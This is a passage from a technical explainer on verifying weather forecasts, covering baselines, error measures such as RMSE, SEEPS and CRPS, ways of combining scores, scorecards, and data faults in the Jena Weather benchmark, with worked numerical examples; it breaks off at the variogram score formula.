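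Persistence has more than twice climatology's RMSE for temperature because it repeats raw values from a different part of the season. Informer and N-BEATS would look impressive if compared only with persistence, since their errors are roughly 30 to 50% lower, but both are far worse than climatology. Persistence++ includes a physical forecast among its inputs, so it isn't a purely statistical baseline. Climatology++ uses only past values of the variable it predicts, and it beat both networks on all four tasks. An equal average of the three improved methods did better than any one of them, with a skill of 0.063 for temperature in weeks 3 and 4.

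More recent neural models are much stronger than Informer, but simple corrections still improve them. Guan and colleagues refitted MicroDuet's two components every day using data available at the time. Correcting AIFS-SUBS with them in 2025 doubled its average skill score from 0.03. ECMWF's physical forecasts for 2017 to 2021, corrected the same way, outperformed FuXi-S2S, a deep learning model for the same forecast range, on at least 96% of the grid for every variable and lead time.

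The hardest test was PoET, a transformer-based system that had already corrected ECMWF's forecasts. The simple methods raised its 2024 skill by 5 to 7% for temperature and by 68 to 98% for precipitation. For precipitation, Persistence++ contributed more than the other component, so PoET had not used all the information in the latest observations.

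## Choosing error measures for each variable

When Zeng and colleagues tested five transformers on the Weather dataset, repeating the last reading gave a lower absolute error than all five but a higher squared error than the best of them. The two measures are lowest for different kinds of forecast, so the choice of measure partly determines which forecaster ranks first.

### The mean, the median and the bias

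Suppose a town has a one in five chance of 10 mm of rain each afternoon and is otherwise dry. Five typical afternoons bring 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 mm. The table gives the scores for two forecasts that never change.

| Forecast | RMSE (mm) | MAE (mm) | Bias (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm every day (the mean) | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 0 mm every day (the median) | 4.5 | 2.0 | −2 |

Forecasting the mean of the possible outcomes minimizes RMSE, and forecasting the median minimizes MAE. Both measures can mislead for rainfall. When most of the possible outcomes are dry and the rest are heavy rain, the forecast with the lowest RMSE is light rain, which is not one of the likely outcomes, and the forecast with the lowest MAE is no rain at all.

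Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, show the same effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes from a skewed distribution. Their hypothetical forecasters all know the true distribution but issue different numbers from it. Issuing the mean gives a lower RMSE than issuing the median (7.58 against 7.75), but a higher MAE (5.09 against 5.00). A third forecaster, who issues the 90th percentile, does far worse on both measures but scores best on a quantile loss that penalizes forecasting too low nine times as heavily as forecasting too high, as someone guarding against floods might. For temperature, whose errors are roughly symmetric, the mean and median are nearly equal, so the choice matters less.

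Bias is the average error with its sign:

bias(τ) = (1/N) Σ [f(t, τ) − o(t + τ)]

Bias can be small even when individual errors are large, because positive and negative errors cancel. The ten-day temperature sample's bias of 0.8 °C therefore doesn't show how large its individual errors are. A model that is 2 °C too warm every night and 2 °C too cold every day has a bias of zero, so bias should be calculated separately for each season and time of day. Bias from a single test year can also be misleading. In 2020, every model in *WeatherBench 2* had a cold bias over Siberia because none fully predicted a persistent heat wave there.

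### Errors without units

MASE, the mean absolute scaled error, divides the MAE by that of a naive forecast, so that errors in degrees and hectopascals become comparable. In the original definition, the naive forecast repeats the previous value throughout the n training readings:

MASE = MAE / [(1/(n − 1)) Σ |o(t) − o(t − 1)|]

Mean absolute scaled error (MASE), like MAE, rewards forecasting the median. But it divides by a naive forecast's error on the training years, often at a different lead time, so it can misrepresent how a model compares with persistence on the test years. In the Jena exercise, the LSTM's test MAE was 2.55 °C, while persistence had an MAE of 2.62 °C on the test years and 2.44 °C on the easier validation years. Dividing the LSTM's error by 2.62 gives 0.97, which correctly shows that it beat persistence. If the training years were as easy as the validation years, dividing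 by their persistence error would give 1.05, and the LSTM would wrongly appear worse than persistence.

Lead time can distort MASE even more. If temperature changes by an average of 0.6 °C from one hour to the next, a very good day-ahead forecast with an MAE of 1.5 °C has a MASE of 2.5. For weather, it is better to compute the naive error on the test data at the forecast's own lead time. MASE is then 1 minus the MAE skill score against persistence.

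The mean absolute percentage error divides each error by the outcome:

MAPE = (100/N) Σ |f − o| / |o|

There is little reason to use mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) for weather. It divides each error by the observed value, so it can become very large when that value is near zero. In the ten-day sample, the forecast of 5 °C for a day that reached −1 °C has an error of 600%, and MAPE is 76%. Without that day it is 17%. Converting the temperatures to kelvin lowers MAPE for all ten days to 1%, although the forecasts are the same. For wind speed, MAPE favours forecasts that are too low, because their error can't exceed 100%, while the error of a forecast that is too high has no limit. For hourly rain, MAPE is usually undefined because a dry hour means dividing by zero.

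### Anomaly correlation

The anomaly correlation compares the pattern of forecast anomalies f′ with that of observed anomalies o′:

ACC = Σ f′o′ / √(Σ f′² · Σ o′²)

For global models, the sums run over the grid points of one map, weighted by area, and the result is averaged over all start times. A forecast with a perfect pattern scores 1. *WeatherBench 2* quotes ECMWF's rule of thumb that the forecast positions of weather systems are no longer useful when the score is below 0.6.

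The anomaly correlation is high when a forecast puts highs and lows in the right places, even if their overall strength is wrong. With a climatology of 14 °C, the ten-day sample has an anomaly correlation of 0.90. Halving every forecast anomaly leaves that value unchanged but raises the MSE from 10 to 22.6 °C². An evaluation should therefore report the RMSE alongside the anomaly correlation.

### Why blurred forecasts win

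Suppose ten towns lie in a row from west to east, and a storm drops 10 mm of rain on the fourth and fifth while the rest stay dry.

| Forecast | MSE (mm²) | RMSE (mm) | MAE (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right storm, two towns too far east | 40 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| Right storm, one town too far east | 20 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| No rain anywhere | 20 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 mm everywhere | 16 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

The first forecast has the storm's size and strength right but gets the worst score, because it is penalized both where it wrongly predicted rain and where it missed the rain that fell. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A forecast of no rain is penalized only in the towns where rain fell, and a forecast that spreads the rain evenly scores even better on squared error.

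A network trained to minimize squared error learns to do the same. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, derive how far it should go. If s is the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the outcomes, and ρ here is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, then in units of the outcomes' variance

MSE = s² + 1 − 2sρ

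As with damped persistence, the MSE is lowest at s = ρ. With a correlation of 0.6, forecasts that vary as much as real weather have an MSE of 0.80, while forecasts with only 60% of that variation have an MSE of 0.64. Forecasts with realistic variation and a better correlation of 0.65 still have a higher MSE, at 0.70. They would need a correlation above 0.68 to get below 0.64.

In *WeatherBench 2*'s comparison of real forecasts, the average of ECMWF's 50 ensemble members likewise had a lower RMSE at longer lead times than HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast. Yet for Hurricane Laura in 2020, that average got the storm's strength and location wrong because it blended many different tracks. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind trained on squared error, and Huawei's Pangu-Weather both forecast a reasonable track but too weak a storm.

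### Variance and power spectra

The simplest check for blurring is the ratio s, which should be computed on anomalies because the seasonal cycle can hide almost any amount of smoothing. At the station whose normal temperature swings 10 °C either side of its average, forecasts whose anomalies are half the proper size have a ratio of 0.94 on raw temperatures but 0.5 on anomalies. A good forecast of the mean should have a ratio close to ρ, but that ratio is a fault when users want realistic storms or gusts.

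For maps, a power spectrum gives the variance at each wavelength, from continent-sized waves to small storms. Blurring removes the short waves first. In *WeatherBench 2*, HRES kept nearly the same spectrum at every lead time. For most variables, the learned models lost small-scale variance between lead times of six hours and three days, then changed little. This timing matches their training, which minimized the error over one to three days.

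Subich and colleagues measured the smoothing in GraphCast and then removed most of it. In its five-day forecasts, a quarter of the variance was missing at wavelengths of about 1,250 km, on a grid with points less than 30 km apart. They split the squared error at each wavelength into two parts:

MSE = (s − 1)² + 2s(1 − ρ)

For a forecast with no mean bias, the mean squared error divided by the observed variance is (1 − s)² + 2s(1 − r), where s is the forecast's standard deviation divided by the observed one and r is the correlation between forecast and observations. Blurring a forecast reduces s, which shrinks the second term and can lower the total error. A modified measure removes this advantage by replacing the factor s in the second term with the larger of s² and 1. With a correlation of 0.6, a realistic forecast (s = 1) has an error of 0.80 under both measures, but the error of a blurred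 forecast (s = 0.6) rises from 0.64 to 0.96.

Retraining GraphCast with this measure took about 26 GPU-days. In tests on 2022, its tropical cyclones no longer weakened with lead time relative to those in ECMWF's analysis, and its errors in storm position were unchanged. Subich and colleagues report that effective resolution improved from 1,250 km to 160 km, but the two figures are defined differently. The 1,250 km figure is the scale at which the original model has too little variance, while 160 km is the scale at which the retrained model starts to have too much.

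A good spectrum does not prove that a forecast has skill, because a weather map from a random date in the same season has a perfect one. A version of the retrained GraphCast optimised only for six-hour forecasts produced plenty of small-scale detail, but its longer forecasts correlated less well with the real weather at every scale.

The variance check still works at a single station, where there is no map. If the forecaster issues an hourly sequence, an evaluator can also compare the variance of its hour-to-hour changes with the variance of those changes in the readings.

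### Scores on extremes

Scoring forecasts of extremes only on the days when one occurred is misleading, because it ignores false alarms. A forecaster who predicts a record every day would score very well.

Scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes also makes good forecasts look biased. *Beyond the record* (2026) points out that even an ideal forecast of the mean will fall further below the outcomes as the chosen outcomes become more extreme. For normally distributed anomalies, an ideal forecast with a correlation of 0.8 captures on average 0.8², or 64%, of the anomaly, so on days 10 °C above normal it will average 6.4 °C above normal. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

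A better method scores every day but counts only the part of the error beyond a threshold. With a threshold of 30 °C, it replaces any forecast or outcome below 30 °C with 30 °C before calculating the error. A forecast of 33 °C for a day that reaches 28 °C then has an error of 3 °C, as does a forecast of 28 °C for a day that reaches 33 °C. If both values are below 30 °C, the error is zero.

The choice of evaluation method can reverse the ranking of models. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) compares HRES with three learned models on record heat, cold and wind in 2022. HRES came out ahead on the days when records fell, but it came last at longer lead times when scored by threshold-weighted squared error over all days. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) explain that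 the learned models forecast records less often, so most of their error came from misses, while most of HRES's came from false alarms. Someone who mainly fears a missed heat wave could reasonably still prefer HRES, provided they also count its false alarms.

### Wind, humidity and sunshine

Wind direction is circular, so a forecast of 350° for a wind from 10° is wrong by 20°, not 340°. The signed error is

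d = [(f − o + 180) mod 360] − 180

and the mean of |d| works as an MAE. It misleads in light winds, when the direction wanders and hardly matters, so it is sensible to leave out hours with observed winds below about 2 m/s. The alternative is to score the eastward component u and northward component v together:

vector RMSE = √{(1/N) Σ [(u_f − u_o)² + (v_f − v_o)²]}

The vector wind error weights direction errors by wind speed. A 20° error in direction alone gives a vector error of 3.5 m/s in a 10 m/s wind but only 0.7 m/s in a 2 m/s wind.

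A forecast gets the best vector score by predicting the mean of each component, which can make the wind too weak. If a 10 m/s wind is equally likely to come from the southwest or the northwest, the average of the two is a west wind of 7.1 m/s. Both components are right on average, but the speed is 29% too low. *WeatherBench 2* reports a similar bias in GraphCast, whose wind speeds were increasingly too low at longer lead times although neither component was biased. Wind speed therefore needs a bias check separate from those for its components.

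Relative humidity has a ceiling of 100%, so forecasts above that should be cut to 100% before scoring, which can't increase their error. If a night is equally likely to end at 80% or at 100% (saturated air), the forecast with the lowest RMSE is 90%, which never indicates fog. A yes-or-no score for near-saturated air can detect this failure. Temperature errors also affect relative humidity. With the same moisture, air that is 1 °C too warm lowers a reading of 80% by about five points. Scoring the dew point as well shows whether the moisture itself was wrong.

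For solar radiation, the error should be computed over daylight hours only, because including an equal number of dark hours halves the MAE. During the day, the sky at a given hour is often either clear or overcast, so the forecast with the lowest RMSE lies between the two, at a value that seldom occurs. A histogram of forecast and observed clear-sky ratios shows this.

### Rain

Because most hours are dry, rain needs one measure for whether it falls and another for how much. Each forecast of whether it falls is a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct negative. The share of correct forecasts is a poor summary of these, as a case in *Forecast verification* shows. In 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army forecast tornadoes with 28 hits, 23 misses, 72 false alarms and 2,680 correct negatives. He was right 96.6% of the time, but he would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had never forecast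 a tornado.

The equitable threat score, which Hamill and Juras used for US rain, gives no credit for that:

ETS = (hits − h) / (hits + misses + false alarms − h)

where h = (hits + misses)(hits + false alarms) / total is the number of hits expected by luck. Finley scores 0.22 and the permanent "no" scores zero. The measure rewards hits on uncommon events, but can't distinguish a forecaster with many misses from one with many false alarms. Its companion is the frequency bias, the number of "yes" forecasts divided by the number of events. Finley's was 1.96, so he forecast tornadoes about twice as often as they occurred.

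For rain amounts, weather centres use SEEPS, the stable equitable error in probability space. It sorts each day into dry, light or heavy, with the boundary set so that light rain is twice as common as heavy rain at that location. The penalties depend on how often the place is dry. Where half the days are dry, they are:

| | Dry observed | Light observed | Heavy observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry forecast | 0 | 1 | 4 |
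| Light forecast | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Heavy forecast | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

SEEPS gives an average penalty of exactly 1 to anyone who forecasts the same category every day, so always forecasting drizzle earns no credit. In *WeatherBench 2*, HRES was the best model for rain on SEEPS, but the order reversed under RMSE, which favoured the blurrier forecasts. SEEPS is misleading where rain is very rare or almost constant, so the benchmark leaves out places that are dry on fewer than 10% or more than 85% of days. SEEPS also treats a heavy shower and rain that causes a catastrophic flood alike.

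For rain maps, the fractions skill score relaxes the demand for an exact location. It compares the share of wet points in the forecast, P_f, with the observed share, P_o, inside a window that slides across the map:

FSS = 1 − Σ (P_f − P_o)² / (Σ P_f² + Σ P_o²)

The forecast that places the storm two towns too far east scores 0 town by town, 0.40 with a window of three towns and 0.71 with a window of five. The usual threshold for a useful forecast is 0.5 plus half the observed share of wet towns, which is 0.6 here, so this forecast is useful at a scale of five towns. With 5 mm as the limit for a wet town, the flat forecast scores 0 with every window. The score can also be misleadingly high, because a window as wide as the whole region gives a perfect score to any forecast with the right number of wet towns, wherever they are.

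### Ensembles and CRPS

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the error of a whole distribution. It extends the ranked probability score of the AI Weather Quest from five categories to every possible threshold. For an ensemble with M members x and an outcome y,

CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The first term of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the ensemble members' average distance from the outcome, and the second lowers the score according to how far apart the members are. With a single member the second term is zero, so the average CRPS equals the mean absolute error (MAE).

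| Outcome | CRPS of 10, 12, 13, 17 °C | CRPS of 12, 13, 13, 14 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 14 °C | 1.13 | 0.63 |
| 18 °C | 3.63 | 4.63 |

For the wide ensemble and an outcome of 14 °C, the members' average distance from the outcome is 2.5 and the credit is 1.375, so the CRPS is about 1.13. The narrow ensemble scores better than the wide one when the outcome is close to the forecast and worse when it is far away. Over many forecasts, CRPS is lower when the forecast probabilities match the observed frequencies. *WeatherBench 2* replaces M² with M(M − 1) in the credit, which removes the penalty for having few members. This lowers the wide ensemble's score from 1.13 to 0.67, so published scores for small ensembles are comparable only if they use the same version of the formula.

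CRPS can mislead because it treats each place separately. An ensemble can score well at every station while none of its members is a plausible weather map. An average CRPS also leaves open whether the ensemble is too narrow, which is what the spread–error check is for:

spread–error ratio = √(average ensemble variance) / RMSE of the ensemble average

A reliable ensemble has a ratio close to 1. If the ensemble average has an RMSE of 3 °C over a season, the wide ensemble's spread gives a ratio of 0.98 and the narrow one's gives 0.27. With very few members, even a perfect ensemble falls short of 1, reaching only 0.89 with four. The ratio does not measure skill, since an ensemble of past years also scores about 1, and a global value can hide a spread that is too small in the tropics and too large elsewhere. A rank histogram gives more detail by counting how often the outcome falls below all the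 members, between each neighbouring pair, or above them all. In a reliable ensemble, these counts are about equal.

That check has to use all days. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports that 62 to 63% of heat records at 5,778 stations were hotter than every member of ECMWF's physical ensemble, compared with 50 to 52% for two learned ensembles. Records are chosen because they were extreme, so even a reliable ensemble would miss more of them than its rank histogram suggests. The Brier score, the mean squared error of the forecast probabilities, is stronger evidence because it also counts false alarms. For records three days ahead, it was 10% lower for one learned ensemble than for the physical ensemble, and 7% lower for the other.

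### Potential CRPS

Comparing a learned model with a physical one on RMSE may be unfair, because developers can train the learned model to minimize squared error. Gneiting and colleagues proposed in 2025 to convert both into probability forecasts first and then compare those. The potential CRPS is the average CRPS after the conversion, which works in three steps:

1. Collect a model's forecasts and their outcomes for one variable, place and lead time.
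2. Find the set of distributions with the lowest average CRPS, on the condition that a higher forecast never lowers the probability of exceeding any threshold.
3. Report that lowest average.

For example, forecasts of 1, 2, 3 and 4 °C might be followed by temperatures of 3, 2, 5 and 6 °C. The first two outcomes are in the wrong order, so the method pools them and replaces both forecasts with an even chance of 2 or 3 °C, which has a CRPS of 0.25. It replaces the other two with certain forecasts of 5 and 6 °C, which have a CRPS of zero. The potential CRPS is the average over the four cases, 0.125. It would be the same if the forecasts had been 10, 20, 30 and 40 °C, because only their order matters. Four cases are too few to justify certainty about the last two outcomes, which is why the method needs hundreds. In the simulation with the mean and the median, every forecaster had the same potential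 CRPS of 3.52, because they all had the same information.

Gneiting and colleagues applied potential CRPS to forecasts for 2020 of pressure, temperature and wind near the surface, one to ten days ahead. All the models started from ECMWF's operational analysis and were scored against it. GraphCast had a lower potential CRPS than HRES and Pangu-Weather for every variable and lead time. Pangu-Weather generally beat HRES on pressure and wind but did worse on temperature. For versions started from ERA5, the temperature ranking depended on which analysis they were scored against. GraphCast's lower RMSE is therefore not due only to shrinking its anomalies. The potential CRPS of HRES was also close to the actual CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble, so potential CRPS is a fair guide to what a probabilistic version of a model could achieve.

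Biegert and colleagues extended the method to extremes, using ERA5 as the truth. GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for every variable, record type and lead time.

The main objection to potential CRPS is that it measures what a forecast could become after correction, but people who use the raw numbers still get the weak storms. Gneiting and colleagues themselves prefer to name the error measure in advance whenever it treats all competitors fairly.

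The conversion is also fitted to the test data, which makes every model's score look better. Biegert and colleagues checked this by fitting it on 2018 and 2019 and testing on 2020, and the order of Pangu-Weather and HRES stayed largely the same, even for the top and bottom 1% of values. A conversion fitted to past outcomes gives zero probability to record-breaking values, so every model gets the same score on them. Biegert, Resin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression*, found that the converted distributions are also not fully reliable on new data. Smoothing them changed the average CRPS for wind only from 0.4397 to 0.4395, so this flaw hardly affects rankings.

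Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026), in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, fitted the conversion on separate data and applied it to African rainfall. The learned models were typically about 5% better than ECMWF's physical ensemble, though the ensemble was still better in dry, high-elevation areas. Some test years overlapped with the learned models' training data, so the 5% figure may slightly overstate their advantage.

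The conversion also doesn't remove every advantage of averaging. If the average of a large, reliable ensemble has a correlation of 0.8 with the outcomes, a single member has a correlation of only 0.64, because it contains random detail. For normally distributed weather, the average would have a potential CRPS 22% lower than the member's, although both come from the same model. A network trained on squared error, such as GraphCast, resembles the average, while HRES is closer to a single member, so some of GraphCast's lead could come from this difference. Comparing ensembles with ensembles avoids the problem.

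### Measures by type of variable

| Variable or forecast | Main measure | Companion check |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, pressure | RMSE, or MAE if the forecast is meant as a median | Bias by season and hour; variance of anomalies |
| Pressure patterns on a map | RMSE | Anomaly correlation; power spectrum |
| Wind speed | RMSE | Bias; threshold-weighted error for strong winds |
| Wind direction | Mean circular error without calm hours, or vector RMSE | Bias of wind speed |
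| Humidity | MAE of relative humidity, cut to 0–100% | Dew point error; yes-or-no score near saturation |
| Solar radiation | RMSE in daylight | Histogram of clear-sky ratios |
| Rain or no rain | Equitable threat score | Frequency bias |
| Rain amount at a station | SEEPS | Threshold-weighted error for heavy rain |
| Rain on a map | Fractions skill score at several window sizes | Total rain, forecast against observed |
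| Ensemble or probability forecast | CRPS | Spread–error ratio; rank histogram |
| Single forecasts from learned and physical models | Potential CRPS | RMSE and bias of the forecasts as issued |

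## Combining many variables and lead times

A forecaster that predicts four variables at three lead times has twelve scores, even with one error measure per variable. Papers usually average them, and the average can look good even when half the scores are bad. The table shows invented figures for a forecaster at one station. Each cell gives the forecaster's MAE, then the MAE of persistence (the last value repeated), both divided by the variable's standard deviation in the training years.

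| Variable | 1 hour | 6 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.12 / 0.10 | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.32 / 0.40 |
| Pressure | 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.18 / 0.24 | 0.50 / 0.70 |
| Wind speed | 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.60 / 0.78 | 0.68 / 0.95 |
| Rain | 0.30 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.30 | 0.38 / 0.34 |

The forecaster's mean error over all twelve combinations of variable and lead time is 0.35, against 0.42 for persistence, which gives a skill of 0.17. But it does worse than persistence on every variable at one hour and on rain at every lead time. More than a third of its total advantage comes from temperature at six hours, where persistence forecasts afternoon temperatures for the night.

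Averaging over many time steps hides performance at the shortest lead times even more. Scores on the 21-variable Weather dataset average over every ten-minute step up to the horizon, so the first hour makes up 6 of the 96 steps in a 16-hour forecast and less than 1% of the steps in a five-day one. A model could do much worse than persistence in that hour with almost no effect on its score.

### What to divide by

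To average errors in different units, forecasters usually first divide each error by the standard deviation of its series in the training data, as Sun, Wu and Boning (2025) describe in *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need*. For raw temperatures, that standard deviation includes the seasonal cycle. At the station whose normal temperature swings 10 °C either side of its annual average, it is 7.7 °C for raw temperatures and 3 °C for anomalies, so an error of 1.5 °C counts as 0.20 on the raw scale and 0.50 on the anomaly scale. Rain at many stations has little seasonal cycle, so switching to anomalies would raise the weight of temperature relative to rain by a factor of about 2.6.

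The divisor can also change which model has the lower error. *Beyond Model Ranking* (Feng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports errors on the Weather dataset on the usual scale and after dividing by "the corresponding variance", apparently the variance within each forecast window. At 96 steps, iTransformer's MSE is 0.176 on the usual scale and 2.629 after the division. At 336 steps, TimeMixer has a lower error than iTransformer on the usual scale (0.249 against 0.255), but a higher one after the division (2.107 against 2.032).

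Dividing by the baseline's error, as a skill score does, is easier to interpret. But ratios don't average well arithmetically. If a model has twice the baseline's error on one variable and half on another, the mean ratio is 1.25, which suggests that the model is 25% worse. Swapping the model and the baseline also gives 1.25. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction:

G = exp[(1/K) Σ ln(E_k / B_k)]

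E_k and B_k are the errors of the forecaster and the baseline in cell k, and K is the number of cells. In the two-variable example, G is 1. For the twelve cells in the table, G is 0.93, which gives a skill of 0.07 instead of 0.17.

The two averages differ because an arithmetic mean of errors gives most weight to cells with large errors, usually those at long lead times. The geometric mean gives the same percentage difference equal weight in every cell, even where the absolute difference is trivial. The forecaster's error for pressure at one hour is 50% larger than persistence's, but if pressure has a standard deviation of 8 hPa, the difference is only 0.16 hPa. The geometric mean also fails when a baseline has zero error, as persistence does for rain in a dry month.

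### Weights for users and for the globe

An unweighted average assumes that every cell matters equally. A roofing firm might care only about wind and rain over the next six hours. With equal weight on those four cells, the forecaster and persistence tie at 0.42. If rain counts twice as much as wind, the forecaster's skill is −0.07. Almost any result is possible with the right weights, so it is best to choose them before seeing the scores.

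Choosing which series to include in an average also weights them. *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) compares two versions of a forecaster on electricity data, averaging the errors over 32 series. Across five random selections of 32 series, one version's advantage over the other at 96 steps ranged from −5.1% to +5.5%.

On a latitude–longitude grid, a third of the points lie poleward of 60°, in regions that cover only 13% of the Earth's surface. *WeatherBench 2* corrects for this by giving row i of the grid a weight proportional to its area:

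w(i) = (sin θ_upper − sin θ_lower) / (mean of this difference over all rows)

The angles are the latitudes of the row's edges. A point at 60° gets about half the weight of a point at the equator. The benchmark also multiplies each weight by the fraction of time the pressure level is normally above ground, because the 850 hPa level is below ground in places like Tibet.

Weighting scores by area is a reasonable default, but it gives oceans about 70% of the weight. A model's scores over Europe are more useful to someone choosing a model for Europe.

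### One measurement in many columns

The Jena weather station data, on which Chollet's LSTM barely beat persistence, have 14 columns but far fewer independent quantities. Keras' *Timeseries forecasting for weather prediction* lists the columns, eight of which can be calculated from temperature, pressure and relative humidity using standard formulas.

| Column | What it can be computed from |
|---|---|
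| Saturation vapour pressure | Temperature |
| Potential temperature | Temperature, pressure |
| Dew point | Temperature, humidity |
| Vapour pressure | Temperature, humidity |
| Vapour pressure deficit | Temperature, humidity |
| Specific humidity | All three |
| Water vapour concentration | All three |
| Air density | All three |

In the sample row on the Keras page, for example, saturation vapour pressure is 3.33 mbar and vapour pressure is 3.11 mbar. The vapour pressure deficit is the difference, 0.22 mbar, and the relative humidity is the ratio, 93%. So 11 of the 14 columns depend on three measurements, and the other three columns describe the wind.

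An average over the 14 columns mostly measures how well a model predicts temperature and moisture, which take up ten of them. Suppose a model's errors are 10% smaller than those of persistence on those ten columns, but 15% larger on pressure and the three wind columns. The model seems to beat persistence if we average its error ratio over all the columns, which gives 0.97, but seems worse if we count temperature, moisture, pressure and wind once each, which gives 1.03.

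The extra columns allow a simple test of whether a model's outputs are consistent. If the model forecasts the mean of each column, its vapour pressure deficit should equal its saturation vapour pressure minus its vapour pressure. For relations that aren't sums or differences, the forecast means can differ slightly from the relation without being wrong. For example, if the temperature is equally likely to be 10 or 20 °C, its mean is 15 °C. Saturation vapour pressure at 15 °C is 17.0 mbar, but the mean saturation vapour pressure is 17.8 mbar.

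### Faults in the Weather dataset

The Weather dataset comes from the same institute as the Jena data and has the same redundancy. According to its Hugging Face page, its 21 columns are the 14 quantities above, two columns for rain, three for sunlight, another temperature, and a last column labeled only as the forecast target. The target is presumably the carbon dioxide concentration that *Ellipsoidal time series forecasting* (Wang, 2025) mentions.

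Wang objects to averaging over this mixture because it combines two very different tasks. Dew point, vapour pressure and humidity describe the same parcel of air, while rain depends on clouds kilometres above the station and is zero most of the time. Feng and colleagues found that errors varied widely between the dataset's columns, and that columns more predictable from their own past mostly had smaller errors. Wang also argues that rain doesn't belong in the same model, which is less convincing because falling rain cools and moistens the air at the station.

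The record is also short. It covers only 2020, and the standard split uses the first 70% for training, the next 10% for validation and the last 20% for testing. The test set is therefore 73 days long, from about 19 October to the end of December. No published score on this benchmark includes a summer thunderstorm or a heat wave, and the training data contain no late autumn. Sun and colleagues call the dataset too small and idiosyncratic to be a reliable benchmark. In their tests, a separate linear model for each column had a lower error than three neural networks at all four horizons. (They appear to have chosen the input lengths on the test data, which favours a method that tunes 21 lengths separately.)

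Missing-value codes are a known problem in data from this institute. TensorFlow's *Time series forecasting*, a tutorial on the 14-column Jena data, points out wind speeds of −9999 m/s and replaces them with zero. An online copy of the tutorial includes summary statistics from before the correction. The 70,091 hourly readings of maximum wind speed have a standard deviation of 75.6 m/s, although the highest is 23.5 m/s. Four readings of −9999 are enough to produce that standard deviation.

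If those four readings were left uncorrected, wind would barely affect an average score. The middle half of the wind readings lie between 1.76 and 4.74 m/s, which suggests a true standard deviation of a little over 2 m/s. Dividing the wind errors by 75.6 m/s instead makes their squares count about a thousandth as much as they should.

OpenML distributes a longer 21-variable record from the institute's roof station and marks the −9999 values as missing. This is better than replacing them with zeros, as TensorFlow does, because a zero makes a sensor fault look like calm wind. The minimum of each column in the 2020 benchmark file is quick to check and worth checking before training. Hugging Face supplies that file already standardised, along with the original means and standard deviations, so an implausibly large standard deviation for wind would reveal the problem in that version.

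Other benchmarks have worse faults. Wang found about 10,000 identical readings of 88.29, spanning months, in one of the electricity transformer datasets that papers often use alongside Weather.

### Scorecards

A scorecard gives each combination of variable and lead time its own cell instead of averaging over them. Scorecards for global models also separate the pressure levels. In WeatherBench 2's scorecards for single forecasts, each cell contains the model's error, and the cell's colour shows the percentage difference between that error and the error of ECMWF's HRES forecast. The benchmark's developers say that no set of measures can fully describe a good forecast, and they advise against treating the benchmark as a contest with one leaderboard.

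Papers often reduce the scorecard to the share of cells their model wins anyway. In this share, a 0.1% advantage counts as much as a 20% one. The share also depends on which cells are on the card, so it can change even when the forecasts don't. The station forecaster from the first table wins 6 of 12 cells, or 6 of 8 without the one-hour column. If the card had columns for one hour and every sixth hour up to five days, and the forecaster kept winning on everything except rain at the six-hourly lead times, it would win 60 of 84 cells, or 71%.

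Counting each pressure level separately can skew a scorecard even more. Pangu-Weather predicts five variables on 13 levels and four at the surface. On a scorecard with one cell for each of these 69 outputs, a model could win 94% of the cells while losing on every surface variable.

Sonny-ENS had lower errors than ECMWF's ensemble on 96% of 570 combinations, leaving about 23 where it did not. If those 23 are scattered and the differences are small, they hardly matter. If they are all at the first lead time or all for one variable, someone who needs those forecasts may need a different model. The full scorecard shows which is the case. Errors at neighbouring levels and lead times tend to be correlated, so the 570 combinations amount to far fewer than 570 independent tests, which matters when judging whether an advantage could be due to chance.

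### Do the variables fit together?

Even a perfect scorecard can't show whether the predicted variables make sense together. Suppose a winter night is equally likely to be cold and dry or mild and wet, and two ensembles have two members each.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble A | −2 °C, 0 mm | 2 °C, 10 mm |
| Ensemble B | −2 °C, 10 mm | 2 °C, 0 mm |

Ensemble A contains exactly the two possible nights. Ensemble B gives a 50% chance of heavy snow, which can't happen. But both contain the same temperatures and precipitation amounts, so they have the same CRPS, bias and spread for each variable.

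The energy score can tell them apart. It has the same form as the CRPS, but replaces the difference in one variable with the straight-line distance across all of them:

ES = (1/M) Σ ‖xᵢ − y‖ − (1/(2M²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

Standardising first puts the variables on a common scale, so that the two temperatures become −1 and 1, as do the two rain amounts. If the night turns out mild and wet, the members of ensemble A are 2.83 and 0 from the outcome, and those of ensemble B are both 2 from it. The second term is 0.71 for both ensembles. This gives an energy score of 0.71 for ensemble A and 1.29 for ensemble B, where lower is better.

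The energy score changes little when the mistakes are less extreme. If two normally distributed variables have a correlation of 0.8, a forecast that gets each distribution right but treats them as independent has an expected energy score only 3% worse than a perfect forecast. A bias of 0.3 standard deviations in one variable worsens the score by about as much.

The variogram score looks directly at the differences between pairs of variables, or between the same variable at pairs of places:

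VS = Σ w_ij [ |y_i − y_j|^p − (1/M) Σ_m |x_mi − x_mj|^p ]²

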